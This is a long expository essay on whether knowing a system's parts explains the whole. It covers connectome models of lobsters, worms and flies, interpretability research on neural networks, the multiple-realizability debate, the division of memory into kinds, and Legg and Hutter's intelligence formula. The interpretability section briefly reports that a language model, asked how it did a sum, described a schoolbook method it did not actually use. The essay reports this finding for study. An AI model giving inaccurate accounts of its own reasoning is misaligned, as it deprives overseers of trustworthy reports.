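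5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 networks

About a fifth of the simulated networks fired in roughly the right pattern. About 450,000, or 2% of the total, also matched recordings from real lobsters on every feature that the team checked. Networks with almost indistinguishable rhythms could have very different parts, so that a synapse was strong in one and weak in another. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter for the rhythm also vary two- to sixfold in real animals.

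Averaging measurements of parts across many animals can produce a model that doesn't work, even if the circuit works in every animal. Suppose a circuit works whenever the strengths of two synapses multiply to 4. One crab has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. Both are healthy, but averaging them gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so the model fails. Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues showed in 2002 that averaging can fail in this way for realistic model neurons. The healthy crabs share a relation between the two strengths, and measuring either synapse more precisely wouldn't reveal it.

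A later simulation study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, suggests that the properties of the cells need more careful tuning than the synapses between them. If this is true of other circuits, connectomes would be less useful for explaining how circuits work, because they show synapses but reveal little about a cell's electrical behavior.

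Extreme conditions can expose hidden differences between animals. Marder describes experiments in which crabs' circuits cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity. When the changes become extreme, the rhythm breaks down and the circuits behave differently from one another. A researcher who had watched only healthy crabs in comfortable water would have concluded that their circuits were all the same.

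### The worm and the fly

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Skeptics still ask why there is "no convincing digital worm". *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) responds that prospects for brain emulation are much better than in 2005, because researchers now have reconstructed insect brains and far richer data.

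The worm's wiring diagram was not enough to explain how its nervous system works, because it doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often traveled differently from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach distant cells without a synapse. Modelers need experiments that interfere with neurons, though these are slower than recordings. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says that passive recordings alone are rarely enough to determine a model's parameters, as one would expect from the lobster simulations.

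Modelers have had better results with the fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain into a simulation of about 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When one neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the next in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on the first neuron's neurotransmitter, which other researchers had predicted from microscope images. The electrical constants came from earlier work on flies, so the team had to choose only one number, the size of a single synapse's effect.

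They tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in all 100 simulations with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths.

The team then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly lift its proboscis if activated directly, and tested the predictions by activating the neurons with light in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would work, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it ruled out, 4 worked anyway. Overall, 95% of the predictions were correct, though answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, because few types have the effect. A better comparison is with picking 11 types at random, which would have included only one or two that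 worked. The model's accuracy is impressive given that it has only one adjustable number.

Its mistakes are informative too. The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. Cells in the model fire only when stimulated, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. The model also missed a type called Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene that cells need to make signaling chemicals called neuropeptides, which the model leaves out, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

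So a wiring diagram plus simple neurons can explain a good deal of a reflex. The team knew where to put the signal in and where to look for the response only because other researchers had spent years finding out which cells sense sugar and which move the proboscis.

Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues combined wiring with function more directly. They built a network from the connections among 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and adjusted its unknown properties until it could detect motion. The network then predicted the activity of cells across the motion system, although they hadn't trained it on recordings of that activity. Knowing the task gave them information that the connectome lacked.

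### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, shared a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain.

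Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon uses a handful of them to set the speed, turn the fly or start an action such as grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, compute the leg movements.

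The realistic steps therefore come mostly from the controllers, while the brain model steers. Eon compares its approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Eon calls the simulated fly's vision "decorative" because it barely influences behavior. The simulated fly doesn't learn, and it largely lacks internal states such as hunger. Eon says the work doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Shiu told The Transmitter it is fair to say the model isn't a full copy of a fly.

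About two weeks after the announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted a rather funny reply. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) gave a virtual fly body the brain of a worm. The team used random connections to feed signals from 148 sensors in the body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. They left the worm's wiring unchanged.

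The sphinx, a model that joins a worm's connectome to a fly's body, walks very well. The worm's brain can't explain this, because worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons. The trained network produced the walking, and the connectome only had to supply activity varied enough for the network to use. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave realistically without being biologically realistic.

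The control could be more complete. Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's, but a reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tested this. Other reviewers noted that worms wriggle and flies step rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have contributed something useful. Navigating by sight might be much harder to train on top of the worm's network. The sphinx also differs from Eon's model, which used known fly neurons to steer. Still, it shows that a model's realistic walking is weak evidence about its brain.

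One reviewer asked how the team would have known that the model was meaningless if they had put a fly's brain in it. Shiu's earlier paper suggests an answer. Researchers can shuffle the wiring and see whether the behavior survives, as it should if the wiring isn't producing it. They can also silence a neuron in the model and the same neuron in real flies, and compare the results. They can't run that second test on the sphinx, because a worm has no Phantom or Usnea cells.

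Newer connectomes should leave less for modelers to choose by hand. In October 2025 Stuart Berg and colleagues released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. The nerve cord is roughly the fly's spinal cord and contains the motor neurons for its legs, which were missing from the brain connectome that Shiu used. Sarah Pugliese, Brunton and colleagues had already used other maps of the nerve cord to find a promising explanation of how flies walk. In a simulation, they stimulated neurons that carry commands from the brain and found some that set off a rhythm in the leg motor neurons. They then removed cells until only three were left that could still produce the rhythm, few enough for someone to follow what each one does. Modelers still have to match thousands of sensory and motor neurons to the right sensors and muscles before they can replace Eon's hand-chosen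 links with real ones.

### Networks with nothing hidden

Artificial neural networks remove the measurement problem, because anyone who has a network's file can read every weight, rerun the network on the same input, and change any part of it. Even so, in 2019 Lillicrap and Kording found trained networks hard to explain. Interpretability researchers have made progress since then.

They have done best with tiny networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 50 makes 37. They found that it represents each number as positions on circles and adds by combining the angles, using trigonometric formulas. This explains nearly everything the network does. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that networks with slightly different designs can learn a different method for the same sums, so, as with the lobsters, one can't tell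 the mechanism from the performance.

Large language models are much harder to explain. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable stand-in, built from features that often correspond to recognizable ideas, and traced how those features influenced one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

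The team checked such accounts by interfering with the model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Changing the features and seeing the answer change is much better evidence than a correlation, and it is the kind of test Jonas and Kording wanted for brains.

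The method gave the team a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in model produced the same next word as the real one only about half the time. The method also didn't explain how the real model's attention selects which earlier words to use. Each successful account covers only one answer to one prompt.

Interpretability research has a parallel to the digital sphinx. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, split a network's activity into features that people can label. In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to untrained language models with random weights. On standard automatic tests, the features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature with a sensible label may therefore have little to do with how the system works, as was the case with the brightness-sensitive transistors.

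Some researchers would rather build networks that are easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described training small language models with most weights fixed at zero. This let them isolate compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These models need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, so the method doesn't yet help much with the strongest systems.

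The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that researchers understand the mathematics of AI systems but lack what she calls a "cognitive theory" of them. Every part of these systems is visible, and engineers with a complete list of weights can copy a system perfectly and predict any output by running it. But they still want a description of what it is doing in terms of something like goals, concepts and steps.

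### Prediction, control and explanation

Neuroscientists are now training large networks on recordings from brains, so the question of whether knowing the parts explains the whole applies to the networks as well as the brains. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in these models, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink have each released or started building one in 2026. In November 2026, Brunton and Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it.

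Some models predict brain activity well. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of a mouse's visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained on recordings of mice watching action movies. It predicts how the neurons will respond to images the mice haven't seen. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model that predicts how human brains respond to almost any sight or sound, and says that researchers could use it to test theories without human subjects. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that such models can work in new animals partly because large groups of neurons share patterns of activity, and these patterns are often similar in animals doing the same task.

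Most of these models have no body, and Brunton and Mineault also debated whether understanding the brain requires modeling the body. A neuron's activity can depend on the animal's posture, attention and most recent movement. A large enough model might learn these effects from data, but according to the essay in The Transmitter, it is doubtful that anyone could collect enough recordings. Adding a body isn't sufficient either, as the sphinx from Brunton's laboratory shows.

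A model can also predict a neuron's responses well without having found what the neuron responds to. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the same image-recognition network, one with ordinary training and one trained to resist images altered to fool it. Both predicted the responses of cells in a monkey's face-processing areas about equally well. The team then used each network to alter photographs in small steps meant to raise or lower a cell's firing by set amounts. The average correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.86 for the resistant network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, both correlations were lower but the gap was similar.

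Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation that a simple example can illustrate. Suppose a cell responds only to the outline of a face, x₁, and ignores a kind of fine texture, x₂. Photographs vary a lot in outline, with a standard deviation of 1, but hardly at all in this texture, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher fits a model that gets the texture badly wrong:

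predicted response = x₁ + 3x₂

The model still accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the cell's responses to photographs, because the texture feature, x₂, is always close to zero. To raise the response by 1, the researcher changes each feature in proportion to its weight, adding 0.1 to the outline feature, x₁, and 0.3 to x₂. The model predicts a rise of 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1, but the cell's response rises by only 0.1. The altered picture also looks unnatural, because its texture has moved 30 standard deviations. Yet the same model correctly predicts the response to a better model's picture, in which only the outline changes. Wang and colleagues report this pattern in real models, some of which can't produce effective images but can recognize them.

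Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a larger test of the same kind, with target firing rates far outside a cell's normal range. As with Marder's crabs, systems that look the same under ordinary conditions behave differently under extreme ones. Kriegeskorte favors a related method, which he discusses in Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Researchers look for cases where rival models make different predictions, then check which prediction is right.

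Controlling a cell's activity is a stricter test of a model than predicting it, and can tell us something about what the cell does. In Prince's experiment, the better network seemed to rely on the contours of faces and the worse one on textures such as hair. But a network that controls a cell accurately may still be too complicated for anyone to understand. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald. Pavlick is right if researchers stop once they have a working model, but they can at least take the model apart. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) suggests treating AI models as biologists treat laboratory animals, by altering them and seeing what changes.

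An example from physics shows that a model can predict well without explaining what it predicts. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the orbits very well. When they trained it further to give the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best fitted those answers changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* cites Vafa's work and argues that humans are still needed to compress data into something short and teachable. That may already be too strong, since a language model proposed the rule that led Centaur's makers to a short theory of how people choose products.

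Researchers can also use a predictive model to find an explanation that is much simpler than the model. In 2025 Zhuokun Ding, Tolias and colleagues had a digital twin and a wiring map of the same piece of mouse cortex. They used the twin to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. After allowing for how close together the neurons' branches run, they found that neurons that respond to similar features were more likely to connect, but neurons that respond to the same place were not. The twin is as hard to interpret as any other large network, but this rule can be stated in one sentence, and other researchers can test it in other animals without the twin.

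## Whether cognitive functions can be identified without studying the brain

The top-down approach starts from a list of cognitive functions, so a mistake in the list can undermine the work built on it. "Memory" might name one function or several, or it might be an everyday word that doesn't correspond to any particular function. Neuroscience might help correct the list, but many people took an influential philosophical argument to mean that psychologists could do without neuroscience.

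### Hungry octopuses and paper money

Some philosophers used to think that each type of mental state was simply a type of brain state, much as water is H₂O. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, replied that hunger would then have to be the same physical state in every animal that gets hungry. An octopus and a person can both be hungry, although their nervous systems have evolved separately for more than 500 million years and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that at least one mental state has a different physical basis in the two animals, which would be enough to refute the theory.

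Hilary Putnam proposed defining mental states by their roles. A table would describe these roles by giving, for every internal state and input, the probability of each next state and action. For example, a hungry animal that smells food will probably move toward it, and one that has just eaten will probably stop being hungry. Anything in a state that plays this role counts as hungry, whatever it is made of. Different physical mechanisms can therefore carry out the same cognitive function, a claim known as multiple realizability.

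*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. An example is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If silver coins and cheap metal ones have the same face value, people spend the cheap ones and keep the silver. People have paid for things with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed checks. Every payment is a physical event, but a physical description of them all would be a long list of unrelated items, and it wouldn't explain the law. Fodor thought that psychology was probably related to neuroscience as economics is to physics.

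The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Someone in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit, but a description of the caller's muscles and neurons wouldn't explain why the same prediction works for other callers.

Many people reasoned that if the brain is only one of many machines that could run the mind's software, psychologists can work out that software without studying the brain.

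### Comparing minds and brains at the same level of detail

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that cases like the octopus are convincing only because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, then people and octopuses share it, but at that level of detail their brains also have something in common. In finer detail, their hunger differs as well as their brains, since people can get hungry because it is noon and, as far as anyone knows, octopuses do not.

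Eyes are a clearer example. Octopuses and people both have a lens that focuses light on a retina, so in a coarse description their eyes share a function and a mechanism. A more detailed description shows different mechanisms, since an octopus focuses by moving its lens while a person changes the lens's shape, and their retinas contain different pigments. But it also shows different functions, since the two eyes respond to different light and at different speeds. Neither description shows different mechanisms performing exactly the same function.

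Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), turn this objection into a test. Two things count as different realizations only if they do the same job in relevantly different ways, or are "differently the same". Two corkscrews with different colored handles fail the test because color doesn't help to pull corks. A small difference in handle length does affect the pulling, but it's only ordinary variation within one type. Polger and Shapiro conclude that many of the usual examples also fail, including Sur's rewired ferrets. The ferrets saw poorly, so they weren't doing quite the same job as normal ferrets. The mechanism wasn't entirely different either, because their hearing area had developed some of the anatomy of a visual area, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

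The test may be too strict. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts it as useful but argues that more biological cases pass than Polger and Shapiro suggest. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test would probably exclude systems that keep working when their parts change. The lobster's stomach circuit is one such system. Polger and Shapiro could call the differences between lobsters ordinary variation, but explaining the circuit's rhythm requires knowing about them.

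In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) suggest that people still accept multiple realization because they assume minds are literally computers. They point out that digestion can be described as a function from undigested to digested food, yet nobody concludes that stomachs compute. The warning is fair, but thinking seems more like adding than digesting, because a computer that finds a proof has proved the theorem, while a computer that simulates digestion hasn't digested any food. AI systems in 2026 can prove theorems, so it is hard to deny that this ability, at least, is multiply realizable.

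Even if mental states are multiply realizable, meaning that different physical systems can have them, studying the brain could still help identify cognitive functions. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that both sides of the debate wrongly assume that neuroscience can't help psychology if mental states are multiply realizable. Fodor's followers conclude that neuroscience can't help, while Bechtel and Mundale reason that it does help, so mental states aren't multiply realized. But chess is multiply realizable, since people can play it with coconuts on a beach, and someone trying to learn the rules by watching could still learn a lot from the pieces. For example, if the eight pieces in the front row look alike, they probably move alike. Such physical details seem irrelevant to chess players only because they already know the rules, whereas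 psychologists don't yet know the rules of cognition.

This seems right, and it makes the argument about octopuses much less important. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that any coarse-grained description implies multiple realizability, though it doesn't follow that every material would work. It is more useful to ask, case by case, whether studying the brain improves the list of functions.

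### How owls and gerbils locate sounds

In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers should analyze behavior carefully before they look for the circuits behind it. In one of their examples, barn owls locate sounds using fibers of different lengths, while gerbils apparently use two large groups of cells. Someone who studied only the wiring might not guess that the two circuits do the same job.

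The job itself follows from physics. If a sound comes from an angle θ away from straight ahead, it reaches the nearer ear earlier by roughly

Δt = d sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the ears and c is the speed of sound. For ears 20 cm apart, the difference is about 0.58 ms when the sound comes directly from one side. Moving the source one degree away from straight ahead changes it by only 0.01 ms. By 1907 the physicist Lord Rayleigh had used tuning forks to show that people are sensitive to such differences in low-pitched sounds. Nobody had to record from a neuron to discover this function.

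Bechtel and Mundale's objection has some force even here, because owls and gerbils differ in how precisely they can locate sounds as well as in the method they use. Owls can turn toward a sound with an error of about two degrees, whereas gerbils have trouble telling apart two sources less than about 27 degrees apart. People can detect a shift of about one degree, so the objection would be much weaker if the human brain turned out to use the gerbil's method, but that is still in dispute.

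In 2004 Nicol Harper and David McAlpine calculated which arrangement of cells would measure the time difference most accurately. The answer depends on the width of the head and the pitch of the sound. Two large groups work best for a gerbil, and a spread of cells tuned to different directions works best for a barn owl, which uses the timing of much higher sounds. For people, a mixture works best. This style of reasoning, which is the same as in Anderson's rational analysis, explains why owl and gerbil circuits should differ, so it is more useful than arguing over whether they have the same function.

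The example supports Krakauer and colleagues on where to begin, but it was an easy case. Parada and Rossi (2018), in *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?*, note that a skeptic might find many of these ideas familiar, though not all brain scientists practice them. These ideas are also harder to apply to attention or planning, where no formula like Rayleigh's defines the problem. Even for hearing, studying behavior showed what the brain computes but not which of the two methods it uses.

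### How one operation divided memory

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He could still repeat a short list of digits, and his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation.

The psychologist Brenda Milner then asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which is surprisingly difficult. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. This suggests that someone with his injury can learn a motor skill without remembering the practice.

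The results suggested that "memory" covers at least three functions: holding something in mind for a few seconds, remembering events, and learning skills. One patient couldn't establish this, since remembering events could be the hardest of the three and so the first to fail. But in 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned and kept new information normally. Each patient had lost an ability that the other kept, so neither ability can just be a harder version of the other.

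Even evidence from lesions can mislead, as it did with the supposed Donkey Kong transistors. The case for dividing memory into distinct kinds is stronger because researchers tested H.M. for decades with many kinds of material and could say what the tasks he failed had in common.

Behavior and brain damage both helped reveal the division between kinds of memory. William James had distinguished immediate from lasting memory in 1890, and Milner's evidence came from behavioral tests. But few psychologists would have thought to ask whether someone could learn a skill without remembering the lessons if H.M. hadn't had brain surgery.

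In 1995 McClelland and two colleagues offered a functional explanation for part of the division. They argued that a single network that learns new events quickly will overwrite what it learned earlier, so a brain benefits from having one system that stores events fast and another that slowly builds up general knowledge. The argument would apply to machines too, and in principle someone could have worked it out without H.M., but it came about forty years after his case.

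### Whether the everyday categories are real

H.M.'s case divided an everyday category, but some philosophers think such categories could disappear. In 1981 Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland's husband and frequent collaborator, defended eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires may not exist. He argued that our everyday account of the mind is a poor theory because it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or learning, has barely improved since ancient Greece, and doesn't connect with the rest of science. Science could therefore drop the idea of beliefs, as it dropped phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things release.

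Fodor replied that the everyday theory works extremely well. If a friend agrees on the phone to meet your flight on Tuesday, you can predict where the friend's body will be several days later, and no neuroscientist can do that from a brain scan. Phlogiston theory never made predictions this good, though Churchland was right that a useful theory can still be false. Temperature may be a better comparison. In a gas, it is the average energy of the molecules' motion, but even a vacuum can have a temperature. Physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid and kept the word "temperature". Similarly, the word "memory" has stayed in use since H.M. while ideas about memory have changed.

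The psychologist Russell Poldrack, who works on cognitive ontology (the list of mental functions and how they relate), takes a more practical approach. *Language and/or memory* points out that cognitive neuroscience presupposes such a list before it collects any data. In 2006 Poldrack showed how little a brain scan may reveal about which function someone is using. In a database of imaging studies, language tasks activated Broca's area, a region important for speech, about 2.3 times as often as other tasks did. If you initially thought there was a 50% chance that someone was using language, activity there should raise your estimate only to about 70%, since 2.3 / (2.3 + 1) ≈ 0.70.

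Poldrack and colleagues also built the Cognitive Atlas, which links psychological tasks to the concepts they supposedly measure (*The Experiment Factory*). *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* objects that such lists rest mostly on psychologists' common sense. Researchers can test the lists against brain data. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* combined 30 imaging studies of 837 people and trained a program to identify mental functions from almost 7,000 maps of brain activity. But because the program learned existing labels for those functions, its results can't rule out better ones.

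Researchers can also correct the list using behavior alone, without brain scans. In 2019 Ian Eisenberg, Poldrack and colleagues gave 522 people a large set of tasks and questionnaires that psychologists use to measure self-control. Scores on the tasks correlated only weakly with scores on the questionnaires, and the tasks mostly did not predict real-life outcomes such as drinking and debt. These results suggest that "self-control" covers at least two different things.

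When evidence from behaviour and evidence from the brain disagree, it isn't obvious which is misleading. Psychologists derived the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, from statistics on thousands of people. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* reports that these traits don't reliably match brain structure. The traits could be wrong, or cortical thickness could be the wrong thing to measure.

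### Starting from brain activity

Buzsáki (2020) argues in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* that neuroscientists should stop looking for places in the brain that match everyday words. He complains that these words are used as both the thing to explain and the explanation, as in "we remember because we have memory". He would start from patterns of brain activity, find out what they do, and base new categories on the findings.

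One of his laboratory's experiments shows why this is attractive. In 2008 Eva Pastalkova, Buzsáki and colleagues had rats run in a wheel for several seconds between trips through a maze. The rats stayed in one place, but cells in the hippocampus still fired one after another, much as place cells do when a rat runs along a path. The order depended on which way the rat would turn next, even when it was about to turn the wrong way. So navigation and memory, which are separate entries on most lists of cognitive functions, may use the same kind of firing sequence.

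Poeppel and Adolfi consider Buzsáki too pessimistic about the usual way of relating psychology to the brain, and reject his plan to put the brain first. The wheel experiment partly supports them. The experimenters had built a memory task by making the rats alternate left and right turns, and without it they couldn't have known what the sequences predicted. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, make the same objection more generally. A researcher who claims to start without a theory still has to choose which parts to record and which behavior to watch, and the assumptions behind those choices are harder to test if they are left unstated.

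Buzsáki could accept all this and still be right that the first list of functions should be revised. His method looks most useful for finding connections between functions that psychologists treat as separate, whereas studies of patients like H.M. are more useful for showing that what psychologists treat as one function is actually several.

### What trained networks add

Researchers can also test a proposed function by training an artificial network to perform only that function and seeing whether the network comes to resemble part of the brain.

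In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared thousands of image-processing networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Networks that were better at categorizing objects also predicted the cells' responses better, and the best one accounted for about half of the variation that wasn't noise. This was evidence that "recognizing objects" is a reasonable description of what that region does. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found a similar pattern for language. Among 43 models, those that were better at predicting the next word also matched brain recordings better, while scores on other language tests didn't matter much. The later reanalysis by Feghhi and Hadidi makes this result less secure.

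In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers and colleagues objected that such scores don't test what a network and a brain have in common. If the planes in a set of photographs always appear against the sky, a network that detects blue backgrounds could predict the activity of a cell that detects planes. Experiments that separate such features often find differences between networks and people. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed both a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People said it was a cat, while the networks mostly classified it as an elephant.

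Some defenders replied that each network is one hypothesis among many, so one network's failure doesn't refute the approach. The cat example has weakened with time. In 2023, a much larger network from Google chose shape over texture in 87% of such pictures, compared with about 96% for people. But the large comparison of visual networks and Wang and colleagues' work on prediction and control have since confirmed what Bowers and colleagues said about the scores.

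In a 2025 study, Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues made more informative use of the scores by following language models through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas rose mainly while the models were learning grammar. Their later gains in reasoning and knowledge of the world were less closely related to the match, which suggests that the language areas do rather little reasoning.

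### Reasoning without language

Brain evidence had already suggested this. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men couldn't reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve problems with brackets.

Brain imaging gives similar results. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have found that language areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes respond strongly to sentences but very little to arithmetic or difficult memory tasks. Those tasks activate the multiple-demand network, a different set of frontal and parietal areas that becomes more active during many kinds of hard problem. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 people with brain damage. The amount of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted how much fluid intelligence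 (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) they had lost, but damage to the language areas didn't. In 2025 Hope Kean, Fedorenko and colleagues reported that logical puzzles also leave the language areas mostly inactive, and that people with severe aphasia can still solve them.

This is strong evidence that adults can reason without using their language areas. It doesn't show that a child could learn to reason equally well without language, because everyone with aphasia in these studies had spoken normally for years. It also doesn't show that language and reasoning have to be separate. When AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for specialized units in 18 language models, they found units whose removal badly damaged language, but only some of the models had units specialized for reasoning.

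### Findings that would favor each side

H.M. and the aphasia patients are the best evidence that psychologists need to study the brain to identify cognitive functions correctly, but sound localization and the self-control study show that they can sometimes do so without brain data. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could have one team list functions from behavior alone and another from brain data. Each team would then predict which abilities a new group of patients will lose together, and which skills will improve when healthy people practice a different one.

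If the behavioral list repeatedly did better, psychologists could reasonably leave the brain until later, as Fodor's followers recommended. Their case would be stronger still if the same list also described octopuses and AI systems, because it would then reflect the problems being solved and not just human brains. If the brain-based list did better, especially by linking abilities that nobody had thought to connect, Buzsáki's approach would look much stronger. To support eliminativism, a list would also have to leave out anything like memory or belief and still predict what people do at least as well as the everyday list does. So far nobody has produced one.

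## What each approach proposes as targets for artificial general intelligence

A target for AGI specifies what a system must be able to do, or how it must work, to count as generally intelligent. A list of cognitive functions can serve as one. Researchers who start from the mind mostly propose tests and leave the mechanism to engineers. Those who start from the brain more often add conditions on the mechanism, such as limits on data or energy use.

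### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a definition of intelligence meant to apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this definition mathematically.

In their framework, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins both if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent should notice and change its guess.

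An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward, added up over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can't exceed 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies the environment. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

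Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent should always press left (K = 3). In the second, it should alternate between left and right (K = 5). The third is chess, with K set at 20 to keep the numbers manageable. A chess computer that earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1 scores 2^(−20), or about a millionth. A simple learner that earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0 scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32, or about 0.14. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess.

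Nobody can calculate Υ exactly because it depends on K, and finding K would require showing that no shorter program specifies the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run for a very long time, and by Turing's theorem no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore turned the formula into a practical test. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used them as environments and averaged the agents' rewards. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the sampling itself applies the formula's weights. More sophisticated learning agents generally scored higher, as one would hope.

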